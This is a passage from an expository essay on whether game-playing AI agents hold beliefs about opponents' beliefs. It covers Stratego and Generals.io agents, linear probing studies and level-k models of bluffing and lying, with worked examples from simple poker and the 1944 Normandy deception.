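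The closest thing Ataraxos has to a second-order belief is among its networks' inputs. The networks receive the board as a stack of 455 grids, with one number per square (Sokota and colleagues, supplement). Twelve of these grids give the probability, from the opponent's point of view, that each of Ataraxos's own pieces is a Spy, a Scout, a Marshal and so on, assuming that Ataraxos arranged and moved its pieces at random. Ataraxos already knows what its own pieces are, so these numbers describe what the opponent could conclude about them.

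At the start of a game, for example, each piece has a 1 in 40 chance of being the Marshal. Once a piece moves, it can't be the Flag or one of the six Bombs, so the chance rises to roughly 1 in 33. If it moves several squares at once, it must be a Scout.

In content, this is a second-order belief, and the program stores it explicitly, but it belongs to an imaginary opponent who knows the rules and thinks that Ataraxos plays at random. In DeepNash's bluff, the human opponent suspected that a piece was the Marshal because it was chasing his Colonel. A random player might chase a Colonel with any movable piece, so the chase would hardly change the twelve grids, and the chance of a Marshal would remain at a few per cent. The grids contain what an opponent can deduce from the rules, but omit the inferences from purposeful play that most bluffs depend on.

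It is also unclear how much the networks use these inputs. Sokota and colleagues tested removing several parts of the training method but do not report removing these grids. The explicit-variable standard requires the system to use the content when it acts, so the grids satisfy only part of the standard.

Other inputs record evidence that a real opponent could use to infer what Ataraxos's pieces are. For each piece, they show whether it has threatened an enemy piece of a given rank, retreated from one or passed up a chance to attack it. Ataraxos already knows its own pieces, but this record could still help it choose a move, because the opponent saw the same behaviour and may have drawn conclusions from it. A network could learn from these inputs which of its pieces look strong to the opponent, though it might learn only which moves work well after certain histories.

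Ataraxos could calculate a better second-order belief with parts it already has, but its search doesn't do this. Stratego players arrange their pieces independently, so Ataraxos could fill in a plausible arrangement of the opponent's pieces, then run its belief network from the opponent's side to estimate Ataraxos's hidden pieces. The result would approximate what an opponent who knew Ataraxos's strategy should believe.

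### The match against Niemeijer

Niemeijer played his twenty games of full Stratego against Ataraxos over three weeks, so he had time to look for patterns and change his approach. The researchers paid him for each win and draw, so he also had a financial reason to exploit any weakness he found. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered the program's inability to adapt in return a large handicap. Ataraxos still won fifteen games, drew four and lost one, a score of 85% if draws count as half.

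Players who studied Ataraxos's games said that its pieces were harder to identify from their movements than a human's. It used some bluffs less often than people do, and others that people consider too risky. The players also felt that the program was unnaturally lucky and that its opponents seemed to do what it wanted. These are impressions, and Sokota and colleagues do not report how often Ataraxos bluffed or how often its bluffs worked. Still, they describe how a good equilibrium strategy might look to an opponent. If a program moves its strong and weak pieces in similar ways, its opponent will struggle to tell them apart, even if the program has no estimate of which one the opponent suspects.

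### Generals.io and a record of what the opponent has seen

The Generals.io agent also learned by self-play, but it has no belief network and does no search. Each player starts with a hidden base, called a general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. Players see only the squares they own and the squares around them, although a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and soldiers. The limited view allows deception, such as feinting towards one side of the map while sending the real attack around the other.

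Straka and colleagues report that the agent beat the two strongest humans by large margins and finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the game's public ladder. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games there (82.5%), including 70% of those against humans rated at least 100, the strongest group. The researchers did not measure how often it used feints.

The agent handles hidden information mainly by remembering what it has observed. Its inputs include the number of enemy soldiers last seen on each square, how long ago it saw them, and the opponent's total land and army over the last 512 turns. These inputs are records rather than probabilities, so the network has to learn what they imply about the hidden parts of the map.

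One of the agent's inputs may come close to representing the opponent's perspective. According to the rule in Straka and colleagues' supplement, it marks every square next to an enemy square that the agent has seen. The opponent must have seen these squares too, because players can see the squares around their own. (A table in the same supplement instead describes this input as the squares where the agent has observed an enemy unit.) If the first description is right, the agent has a partial record of what its opponent has been able to see. A player would need this information to work out the opponent's beliefs, but it doesn't include any conclusion the opponent might have drawn.

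Human.exe, an older hand-coded program, has a much more explicit state belief. It tracks enemy armies along several possible routes after they leave view, and it uses changes in the scoreboard to infer where the hidden general might be. It lost all thirteen of its rated games against the new agent, so an explicit state belief was not enough to compete with a network that had no separate component for one. The network may still have learned to estimate the general's location, and Straka and colleagues found some signs of this in its internal activity.

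## Can opponent beliefs be found inside trained networks?

The Generals.io network takes in a record of its past observations and outputs a move, and the numbers it computes in between are unlabelled. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) tests language models by asking what one character in a video thinks another believes, but a network that outputs only moves can't answer questions. Researchers instead train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict something such as the opponent's cards from a network's internal activity.

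For every position, the network calculates a list of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a prediction. The researcher records activations from many games along with the right answers, fits the weights to most of these records and tests the probe on the rest. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network. The right answers are easy to obtain when a program deals all the cards. Sokota and colleagues similarly trained Ataraxos's belief network on true piece identities from self-play.

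A nonlinear probe, usually a small network, often predicts better than a linear one, but it may compute the answer itself rather than find it in the activations. Suppose the activations record two cards separately, and the probe has to predict whether they form a pair. A linear probe can't do this, because neither card on its own makes a pair more or less likely. A nonlinear probe can learn to compare the cards, even if the network never does.

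### Baselines and interventions

A successful probe shows that the network's activations contain some information. To show that the network computed this information, a researcher also needs an *input baseline*, a probe of the same kind trained on the network's raw input. If the baseline does just as well, the network may only have passed its input along. To show that the network uses the information, the researcher needs an *intervention*, which means changing the activations without changing the game and checking whether the network's choices change as expected.

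Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used both checks in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, a study of three language models playing small games. In one kind of game, the model and an opponent with a fixed strategy repeatedly chose between two actions. Another was a version of Kuhn poker enlarged to three players, twenty cards and up to three rounds of betting. Linear probes recovered the opponent's strategy or card more accurately than the models reported it when asked directly.

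The input baseline estimated how often the opponent chose each action nearly as well as the probe did, which is unsurprising because the input lists the opponent's past actions. But the baseline stayed near chance at identifying the game's equilibrium and at deciding which of two described types the opponent was. Neither answer is a simple weighted sum of the facts in the prompt, so the models must have done some of the calculation.

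Sobotka and colleagues intervened by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations, for example to push a model towards representing a stronger card in an opponent's hand. They checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it made when the opponent really had such a card and bet accordingly. In the two-action games, the choices moved in the right direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For one model playing poker, the figure was close to chance.

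A weak effect like this could mean that the model holds an accurate belief but uses it poorly, or that it acts on a richer representation and the probe has found only part of it. In the two-action games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play about 95% of the time. A network can therefore contain information that would improve its play and largely fail to use it, which is why the used-information standard requires more than decoding.

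These general-purpose language models were not trained to find an equilibrium. The probes also tested only for facts about the game, such as an opponent's card or the equilibrium, and not for what the opponent believed.

### A network trained on poker records

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained an 87-million-parameter network on poker, using the design of GPT-2, an early language model. A script generated the training data, written records of more than two million hands of six-player no-limit hold'em. The simulated players estimated their *equity*, or chance of winning, and then followed rules of thumb. Random settings made some players tighter, more aggressive or more inclined to bluff than others.

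The network learned to fill in missing parts of these records, so it learned to predict what simulated players would do. It did not play to win or approximate an equilibrium.

A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pairs, about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe about 98% of the time. But the rank can be worked out from cards that appear in the record, so it is not a belief about anything hidden. The nonlinear probe may also have done better partly because it can compare the cards itself.

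The equity test comes closer to testing for a belief, because equity depends on the opponents' cards. When the researchers hid every private card except the first player's, a nonlinear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with that player's equity, which accounts for about a third of the variation (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

Equity was easiest to decode in the network's earliest layers. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard whatever they don't need for the final prediction. But the early layers are closest to the input, so a probe could find the first player's cards there and estimate the equity from them itself. A baseline probe trained on the input would help decide between these explanations, but the study doesn't report one.

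The researchers also offer a theoretical reason to expect beliefs in such a network. If b(s) is the probability of each possible hidden state s, then the probability of a future event F is

P(F | history) = Σ b(s) × v(s),

where v(s) is the probability of F if the hidden state is s. A network that stored the beliefs b(s) could therefore predict events with a simple weighted sum. This shows that stored beliefs would be useful for prediction, but not that the network has them. By the same reasoning, a linear probe should be able to read the chance of winning from stored beliefs, but the reported correlation comes from a nonlinear one. An appendix also mentions "causal edits" to the activations, although the study reports no results from any.

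Even a perfect equity probe would not have found an opponent's belief. In the one-bet game, a bettor whose bet is called always wins with the king and always loses with the jack, so her equity changes from one extreme to the other depending on her card. The caller's belief after a bet is the same in both cases because he can't see her card.

### A network that learned Indian Rummy

A more recent study probes a network that learned Indian Rummy by playing. Each player holds thirteen cards and tries to arrange them all into sequences and sets. On each turn, a player draws a card from either the face-down deck or the top of the open pile, then discards one face up. The opponent can see which card was drawn if it came from the open pile.

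In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a network to copy a strong hand-written program, then improved the network by reinforcement learning against two weaker programs. The network won 53.9% of its games against the strong program, which tracks its opponent's draws and discards. Because the network learned against fixed opponents, there is no particular reason to expect it to approach equilibrium.

Mohan then used a linear probe to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held. The thirteen cards the probe ranked most likely included 47.2% of the opponent's hand, or about six cards. A card-counting baseline, which treated every card not in the network's hand or the discards as equally likely, found 37.3%, or just under five. Across all cards, the probe ranked a card in the opponent's hand above one outside it 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the baseline.

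Mohan concludes that the network has learned to infer hidden cards from the opponent's draws and discards. This may be true, but the baseline was too weak to show it. The network's input marks every card that the opponent has taken from the open pile. Any such card that the opponent hasn't since discarded must still be in their hand, yet the baseline, as Mohan describes it, assigns it no higher a probability of being there than a card nobody has seen.

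Mohan doesn't report how many such cards the opponent held, but if the average was three, someone who read these off the input and guessed the other ten from the 32 or so remaining cards would get 3 + 10 × 10/32 ≈ 6.1 cards right on average, or 47% of the hand. A linear probe on the raw input would have shown how much the network added, and an intervention would have shown whether the network used that information. In any case, the target was a state belief.

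### What another agent wants or sees

Some older experiments looked for information about other agents' minds. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three cooperating agents to cover three landmarks, one each. Each agent's network received fourteen numbers giving the agent's position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents. The researchers tried to use each network's activations to predict where the other agents would end up.

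Probe success was misleading at first because agents trained with the usual method developed favourite landmarks. In one run, an agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the episodes where the team covered all three, so a probe could do well by always giving the same answer. Shuffling the agents' roles in every episode removed this shortcut. A linear probe on the first hidden layer was then right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate, and probes on the network's output were no better than chance.

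The study's introduction claims that a linear probe could not decode the same information from the observations. The results section makes only the weaker claim that decoding from the first hidden layer was "numerically better". That difference could arise just because the network calculates distances. An agent's nearest landmark is a good guess at its destination, and finding the nearest landmark takes more than a weighted sum of coordinates. Calculated distances would therefore help the probe, whether or not the network represented anything as a goal.

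*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) adapted an experiment on chimpanzees. A subordinate agent gained 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent could not see and lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant could see. To do well, the subordinate had to combine the food's position with the dominant's position and orientation. After 20 million training steps, the best version took the food in 93.4% of cases where it was safe to do so and left it alone in 99.3% of the others.

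Linear probes could reliably detect whether the dominant saw the food in three of the four versions trained. Accuracy rose from the raw input through the network's layers before falling slightly near the output, which suggests that the network computed the answer. However, the dominant never moved or learned anything. Whether it saw the food depended on geometry, and it had no belief that could be wrong. An opponent in Stratego sees a piece chase a Colonel and then draws a conclusion, and the dominant's line of sight resembles only the seeing.

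### Networks built to hold beliefs about beliefs

Multi-agent reinforcement learning usually treats other agents as part of the environment rather than representing them separately (Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh, *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 2025). A few researchers have instead built second-order beliefs into their agents and measured whether these beliefs help.

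In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) used finished games to train an agent to estimate another player's beliefs. Their procedure feeds the other player's observations into the agent's own belief network, which produces a guess at what that player believed. The agent then learns to predict this guess from its own observations alone.

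In a small example game, one player faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other, and can open a door or listen. Half the time, listening produces a growl that reveals the tiger's door. A second player hears whether there was a growl, but not which door it came from, and has to guess whether the first player will open a door or listen again.

Suppose the second player represents the first player's belief by a single sample, "left" or "right". The sample is "left" half the time whether there was a growl or silence, so it gives no information about which happened. Ten samples from the same belief are much more useful. After a growl, the first player is certain, so all ten samples agree, and they are all "left" with probability ½. After silence, all ten are "left" with probability (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

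As expected, agents with ten samples learned to play well and agents with one sample failed. The part of the network that chose actions received only these samples, so the second-order belief meets the explicit-variable standard.

In a larger game based on Rock-Paper-Scissors, the players walk around collecting objects, and each tries to counter what the other is collecting. Agents with second-order beliefs earned more on average than agents with only state beliefs. This advantage also disappeared when the researchers reduced the ten samples to one.

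Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for predicting each other's beliefs. In their game, an adversary tries to infer which of two landmarks is the target by watching two better-informed agents. Without the extra reward, the informed pair scored 2.21 on average and the adversary scored −15.17. When the pair received the reward, their score rose to 2.76 and the adversary's fell to −17.78. When only the adversary received it, the pair scored 1.64 and the adversary −14.01. These results are preliminary and come from five training runs in one simple game.

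Oguntola and colleagues rewarded these predictions directly because an agent rewarded only for solving a task may find a shortcut, which makes it hard to tell whether it has learned anything about other minds. *MultiMind* (2025) likewise builds second-order beliefs into a program for the party game Werewolf. The program records how much each player suspects every other player, including the program itself. Such designs show that second-order beliefs can be useful to an agent, but not whether Ataraxos or DeepNash developed any without being explicitly designed or trained to.

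### The problem of the public record

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that looks for second-order beliefs inside an agent trained by self-play on a hidden-information game, although one may exist. Even a successful probe would be hard to interpret.

An informed observer's belief about an agent's hand depends on the public history and the agent's strategy. The strategy is fixed after training, so the belief then depends only on the history. In the one-bet game, for example, the observer gives the jack a probability of ¼ after a bet and 1 after a check, because the bettor never checks a king. A probe that distinguishes a bet from a check can therefore recover the observer's belief perfectly. It would succeed on any network that kept a record of the betting, even one that had never learned to play.

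In a larger game, the observer's belief is a complicated function of the history, so an input baseline is more informative. If a linear probe fails on the raw history but succeeds on the activations, the network has probably done part of the calculation. But the network may have been calculating its own range. In self-play, the range, the informed observer's belief and the opponent's belief are the same numbers, apart from an adjustment for the opponent's own cards, so we can't tell which of them a probe trained on such games has detected.

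Intervening on the activations doesn't solve this problem by itself. If a network used its range to decide how often to bluff, changing the range would change its betting too.

To separate the opponent's belief from the range, we need opponents who have different private evidence after the same public history. The agent's input must also include some indication of what that evidence is. Otherwise the input is the same whatever the opponent believes, and the agent's activations can't vary with that belief.

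Ordinary poker provides very little of this. Before any betting, an agent with a pair of aces knows that its opponent is unlikely to hold an ace, so it should expect the opponent to think, on average, that there is a 0.47% chance the agent has aces. An agent with a pair of kings should expect the opponent to put the chance of aces at 0.45%. A probe would have to detect that difference of 0.02 percentage points.

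### A test that could tell the difference

A modified one-bet game would produce much larger differences. In a few hands, the caller receives a private message naming the bettor's card. The message comes from either a reliable source, which is right three times in four, or a contrary source, which is wrong three times in four, and the caller knows which. In some of these hands, the bettor secretly reads the message before she acts. If this is rare enough, the caller will still assume that she bets with a jack one time in three.

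Without a message, a bet is three times as likely to come from a king as from a jack. A reliable "jack" message triples the odds of a jack, making the two cards equally likely. A reliable "king" message divides the original odds by three, so the probability of a jack falls to 1/10. In the last row of the table, the caller also learns from the message that he will lose two chips instead of one if he folds this hand.

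| Message to the caller | Probability he gives the jack after a bet | His best reply | Bettor's result if she bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable source: "jack" | 1/2 | Call | −2 |
| Reliable source: "king" | 1/10 | Fold | +1 |
| Contrary source: "king" | 1/2 | Call | −2 |
| Contrary source: "jack" | 1/10 | Fold | +1 |
| Reliable source: "king"; folding costs two | 1/10 | Call | −2 |

In every row, the public history is a single bet, and an informed observer who hasn't seen the message gives the jack a probability of ¼. A probe for the observer's belief would therefore output ¼ in all five rows, while a probe for the caller's belief should output the numbers in the second column.

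Experimenters would train an agent on this game and fit a linear probe using only hands with the reliable source and the normal cost of folding. They would then test it on the other rows. A probe that had merely found the word in the message would get the contrary source backwards. A probe that had found whether a bluff would pay would pass those two rows but fail the last, where the caller thinks a jack is unlikely and calls anyway. (Calling loses him 1.6 chips on average, which is better than paying two to fold.)

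If the probe passed, the experimenters could intervene on the supposed belief. Suppose the bettor has read a reliable "king", and the experimenters shift her network's activations as if the caller gave the jack a probability of ½ instead of 1/10. She should stop bluffing with the jack but keep betting the king, which now wins two chips because the caller will call. If the shift only discouraged betting, she would check both cards.

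If the shift didn't affect her play, the result would be as ambiguous as the weak effects in the language models, since the probe might have found only part of what the network uses. The last row provides a further check, because the caller there calls whether he assigns the jack a probability of ½ or 1/10. Shifting his supposed belief between these values should therefore leave her bluffing unchanged. If her bluffing did change, the experimenters would probably have altered her estimate of what a bluff earns rather than a representation of what the caller believes.

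## What does level-k reasoning add?

Most of the programs described so far arrive at a bluffing rate without considering what the opponent expects of them, though human card players often do consider this. Crawford (2024) points out in *Strategic Thinking* that traditional game theory builds a model of how people predict each other's decisions into Nash equilibrium. *Level-k reasoning* is a rival model in which players reason for a limited number of steps and can be wrong about each other.

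A *level-0* player does not reason about the opponent and, in the simplest version, chooses each action with equal probability. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) describes a level as a player's belief about how sophisticated the opponents are. The levels are therefore not a scale of intelligence, since an expert who takes her opponent for a level-0 beginner will play at level 1.

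A belief about an opponent's level is primarily a belief about their strategy. A player who has settled on the opponent's level knows what the opponent would do with each card, and any belief about the cards follows from that by Bayes' rule.

### The cycle in the one-bet game

Suppose that a level-0 caller calls half the time. A level-1 bettor with the jack loses half a chip on average by betting and a whole chip by checking, so she bluffs every time. A level-2 caller expects that, and the chain continues:

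| Level | Player | Strategy belief | Probability of a jack after a bet | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bettor | He calls half the time | (she sees her card) | Bet every jack |
| 2 | Caller | She bets every jack | ½ | Call every bet |
| 3 | Bettor | He calls every bet | (she sees her card) | Bet no jacks |
| 4 | Caller | She bets no jacks | 0 | Fold to every bet |
| 5 | Bettor | He folds to every bet | (she sees her card) | Bet every jack |

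(From level 1 upwards, the bettor also bets every king.)

From level 2 upwards, players in this chain attribute to their opponents beliefs that they know to be false, which the equilibrium programs do not do. The level-2 caller is going to call every bet, but he thinks the bettor expects him to call only half the time. A public belief state cannot represent this mistaken expectation. A program that reasoned like the level-2 caller and stored the bettor's supposed expectation would have a second-order belief by the explicit-variable standard. That belief would still be an assumption, because it would not be based on anything the bettor did.

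Deeper nesting doesn't lead to equilibrium here. The level-5 bettor plays exactly like the level-1 bettor, so the choices repeat every four levels, and the bluffing rate alternates between one and zero and never reaches ⅓. Starting the chain from a caller who calls at the equilibrium rate, two times in three, doesn't produce equilibrium either. A level-1 bettor would then be indifferent between betting and checking the jack. If she chose by tossing a coin, the level-2 caller would give the jack a probability of one third after a bet and always call.

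The extra reasoning doesn't make either player safer. A bettor who always bluffs, or never does, is guaranteed an average of only zero chips per hand, compared with a third of a chip at equilibrium. The level-0 and level-2 callers each lose at most half a chip per hand on average, however well the bettor knows them. The level-4 caller, who reasons through the most steps of the three, loses a whole chip per hand to any bettor who notices that he always folds.

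### The cognitive hierarchy model

It is odd to assume that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than oneself. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead let a player who takes k steps expect a mixture of opponents who take anywhere from 0 to k − 1. They assume that the proportion of people taking k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

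where τ is the average number of steps. Each proportion is τ/k times the one before, so additional steps become steadily rarer, which Camerer and colleagues justify by the limits of working memory. With τ = 1.5, 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more.

A k-step player's belief about the proportion of opponents who take h steps is

g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + … + f(k − 1)].

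Players are thus right about the relative proportions of the levels below them, but they overlook everyone who thinks as much as they do or more. As k grows, they overlook fewer people, and their beliefs approach the truth. In the simpler level-k model, beliefs get further from the truth as k grows, because a level-6 player thinks everyone else is at level 5.

This change stops the cycle in the one-bet game. With τ = 1.5, a two-step bettor expects 40% of callers to toss a coin and 60% to think for one step. The one-step callers call every time, because a random bettor's bet doesn't depend on her card. The two-step bettor therefore expects a call with probability 0.4 × ½ + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Bluffing loses money when this probability is above ⅔, so she never bluffs, and neither do bettors who think for more steps. Callers who think for at least one step call every bet. The more steps they take,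 the less likely they think a jack is, but their estimate never falls below 33%, and calling pays whenever it is above 25%.

Across the whole population, bettors bluff with 45% of their jacks and callers call 89% of bets. The equilibrium rates are 33% and 67%, so the model settles on too much bluffing and too much calling. Raising τ does not always fix this. As τ grows, the model approaches any equilibrium that players can reach by repeatedly discarding strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. In the one-bet game, this process discards checking the king and then stops without determining a bluffing rate. Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not approach equilibrium in every game.

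The bettors who take two or more steps are nevertheless right about this population. As long as the callers don't change, these bettors win an average of 0.44 chips per hand by never bluffing, more than the 0.33 that equilibrium guarantees. They have no such guarantee if the callers adapt.

Camerer and colleagues had encountered the same kind of cycle in a market-entry game. Players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only some of them, and entering is profitable only if the market doesn't overfill. If players expected everyone else to be exactly one level below them, those at odd levels would enter only when there was room for more than half the players, and those at even levels only when there was room for fewer than half. In experiments, the number who enter rises smoothly with the room available. The cognitive hierarchy model comes closer to this because its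 two-step players enter only when they think players who reason fewer steps have left room.

### The guessing game

Much of the evidence that people reason in levels comes from a number-guessing game. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people in a classroom to each write down a number from 0 to 100. The person whose number was closest to a fixed multiple of the group's average won 20 German marks, about $13. The multiple was ½ in three groups, ⅔ in four and 4/3 in three, and each group played four rounds.

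When the multiple is ⅔, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. A level-1 player assumes that the others choose at random and average about 50, so it chooses 33. A level-2 player chooses 22, a level-3 player 15, and so on. Each further level moves closer to equilibrium, unlike in the one-bet game.

People didn't carry this reasoning many steps. In the first round with multiples of ½ and ⅔, nobody chose zero, and nearly half the choices were close to those of level 1 or level 2. With ⅔, this meant 30 to 37 for level 1 and 20 to 25 for level 2, and few people chose numbers between these ranges. Only 6% to 10% chose numbers that matched level 3 or higher.

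A player could arrive at a number near 22 without nested beliefs, for example by starting from 100 and repeatedly ruling out numbers too high to win. Nagel used ⅔ partly to test this. Repeatedly multiplying 100 by ⅔ gives 67, 44 and 30, but the guesses did not cluster around those numbers. She also invited the players to explain their choices in writing, and thought their comments supported the level-k account.

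Stopping at level 2 was also good play. When the target was ⅔ of the average, the first guesses averaged 36.7, so the best choice was about 25. A player who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium of zero would have misjudged what the others would guess.

Guesses fell in later rounds. With a multiple of ½, more than half were below 1 by the fourth round. Nagel found no general sign that the players had learned to reason more deeply. When she measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was still two steps, so the players were taking about as many steps as before from a lower starting point. She found that a simple rule of adjustment explained the changes better. Players who had guessed too high relative to the last average aimed lower relative to the next one, and players who had guessed too low aimed higher. About 73% of the changes by players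 who had not won fitted this rule. These groups approached equilibrium much as regret matching does, by correcting errors after each round, without adding levels of reasoning.

Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 sets of results from guessing games. The median estimate of τ was 1.30 and the mean was 1.61. (Their introduction gives 1.61 as the median, but the individual estimates show that it is the mean.) The estimates were 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of eighty-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In 60 other games, including 22 whose equilibria require random play, the median was 1.55. The model fitted better than equilibrium in every set of games they compared, although its adjustable parameter gave it an advantage.

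### Does a person have a level?

An average of 1.5 steps of reasoning describes a group, but a card player usually wants to know about one opponent. If a person's level were stable across games, a player could measure an opponent's level in a guessing game and use it in poker.

Georganas and colleagues tested whether people reason at the same level across games by having the same people play four undercutting games and six two-person guessing games. Players' levels were moderately consistent across the undercutting games. They were not consistent at all across the guessing games, where even the ranking of players by level changed from game to game. According to the published abstract, a person's level in one family of games also did not predict their level in the other. Short tests of strategic reasoning and general intelligence did little to predict a person's level.

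Another of their results is harder to reconcile with level-k reasoning. They changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the opponent did. Every player above level 0 should make that choice, whatever they believe about the opponent, but very few people did, and behaviour hardly changed. Georganas and colleagues suggest that level-k reasoning is one of several rules of thumb, which some games trigger and others don't. The instructions may matter too. An earlier experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford, with similar guessing games, found many more choices that matched a level exactly. But its subjects had first passed a test on calculating best replies.

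A player's level may also change for good reasons. In *Cost of Reasoning and Strategic Sophistication*, Zhao (2020) used mental load to vary how much effort thinking took, what people believed about their opponents, and what they thought their opponents believed. Their levels changed systematically. This fits the idea that a level combines a belief about the opponent with a limit on effort, so a low level in one game may be weak evidence of what the player could do in another. A poker program that assigned its opponent a fixed level would rely on the least stable part of the theory.

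### Lies that cost nothing

Level-k models can explain something that equilibrium has trouble with, which is how an opponent can gain by simply lying. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from the Allied invasion of France in 1944, when the Allies pretended that they would land at Calais and landed in Normandy. An attacker chooses where to land while a defender chooses where to wait. The attacker gains only by landing at the undefended place, and gains more at Calais, where an unexpected attack would have been easier. If a success in Normandy is worth 1 and a success at Calais is worth 1.4, the attacker's gains, which are the defender's losses, are:

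| | Defender guards Normandy | Defender guards Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker lands at Calais | 1.4 | 0 |
| Attacker lands in Normandy | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the attacker lands at Calais with probability 1/(1 + 1.4), or 42%, and the defender guards Normandy with the same probability. The attacker gains 0.58 on average.

Suppose the attacker can first send a message, "Calais" or "Normandy", that doesn't affect the payoffs or commit them to a landing site. If both sides are fully rational and know it, the message makes no difference. If the defender guarded Calais more often after hearing "Calais", the attacker would do better by saying "Calais" and landing in Normandy. The defender can hold the attacker to 0.58 by ignoring the message and guarding each place at the equilibrium rate, and the attacker can secure 0.58 by sending messages that reveal nothing. Neither can do better against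 a rational opponent, so the message carries no information and doesn't deceive the defender.

Crawford then adds players who reason in levels. The simplest attacker tells the truth, and the simplest defender believes him. The next attacker lies to exploit the believer, and the next defender expects a lie and does the opposite of what the message suggests. An attacker who expects that reaction tells the truth again, so the levels alternate here as well. At every level, an attacker is either a truth-teller or a liar, and a defender is either a believer or an inverter. Both kinds of attacker land at Calais, where success is worth more, and differ only in what they announce.

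Alongside these players are *sophisticated* ones, who know how common each kind is and reply to the whole mixture, including each other. Suppose that half of defenders are believers, 20% are inverters and 30% are sophisticated. On the other side, let 40% of attackers be truth-tellers, 40% liars and 20% sophisticated. If the sophisticated defenders guard Calais whatever they hear, a sophisticated attacker has four options:

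| Message | Landing | Defenders in the wrong place | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Calais" | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80 |
| "Normandy" | Calais | Believers | 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.70 |
| "Normandy" | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.50 |
| "Calais" | Calais | Inverters | 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 |

The best option is the one the Allies took, and it earns well over the 0.58 available between fully rational players.

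The sophisticated defenders are in the wrong place even though the lie hasn't misled them. A message of "Calais" comes from a truth-teller two times in three and from a sophisticated attacker one time in three. They guard Calais because doing so loses an average of ⅓, while guarding Normandy loses 1.4 × ⅔, or 0.93. After a message of "Normandy", they guard Calais again, because the sender must be a liar who will attack Calais. The scheme therefore needs honest attackers as much as it needs credulous defenders, because without honest attackers a sophisticated defender would have no reason to believe a message of "Calais".

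The result depends on the mix of player types. If there were many more believers, attackers would do better to announce Normandy and land at Calais, because the prize there is larger. If inverters outnumbered believers, attackers would do best to tell the truth. When sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, they randomise in a way that cancels all gains from fooling anyone, and every kind of attacker gets 0.58 again.

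Crawford takes a case with three believers for every inverter and three liars for every truth-teller. He calculates that the Allied plan is then an equilibrium if believers make up less than 58% of defenders and sophisticated players make up less than 26% of attackers. He considers these proportions plausible. No one can check them against a single landing, so the model shows how such a lie could succeed, but not that this one succeeded for that reason.

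To choose a lie in this model, the sophisticated attacker needs to know how many defenders will respond to each message in each way, but not which kind of defender it is facing. That knowledge is a strategy belief about a population, and Crawford thinks people could learn it from other conflicts that are only roughly similar.

### Bets that cost a chip

A bluff with the jack resembles the false message, but in the one-bet game it pays even against a caller who knows how often the bettor bluffs.

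The difference comes from the cost of the bet. If the bet is s chips instead of one, then by Kuhn's formula the bettor bluffs with a fraction s/(2 + s) of her jacks and wins s/(2 + s) chips on average. Both values are about 0.05 for a bet of a tenth of a chip and zero for a bet of nothing. A free bet would only be an announcement, "I have the king", and the caller could ignore it and compare cards at no extra cost. When the bet is one chip, he has to pay a chip to find out whether she is bluffing, however accurate his beliefs about her are.

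The same holds for invasions. Crawford describes a model by Kenneth Hendricks and Preston McAfee in which the attacker sends real forces to the wrong place to mislead the defender, who sees only an unreliable signal of where they went. At equilibrium, the attacker sometimes tries to deceive the defender and sometimes succeeds, although both sides are fully rational. Crawford objects that faking an army at Calais took few resources compared with the forces at stake, so the Allied feint was closer to talk than to a bet. Such a feint needs defenders who take it at face value, or at least enough honest attackers to make it credible, whereas a bluff at cards needs only a player who would also bet with kings.

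## What does theory of mind add against actual opponents?

An equilibrium bettor in the one-bet game wins a third of a chip per hand on average, however badly the caller plays. If he calls only 40% of her bets instead of two in three, betting a jack earns her 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2 chips on average and checking it earns −1, so she does best to bluff with every jack. Her average winnings then rise from 1/3 to 0.6 chips per hand, but they fall to zero if he notices and starts calling every bet.

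She can also settle for something in between:

| Share of jacks she bets | Winnings if he calls 40% | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

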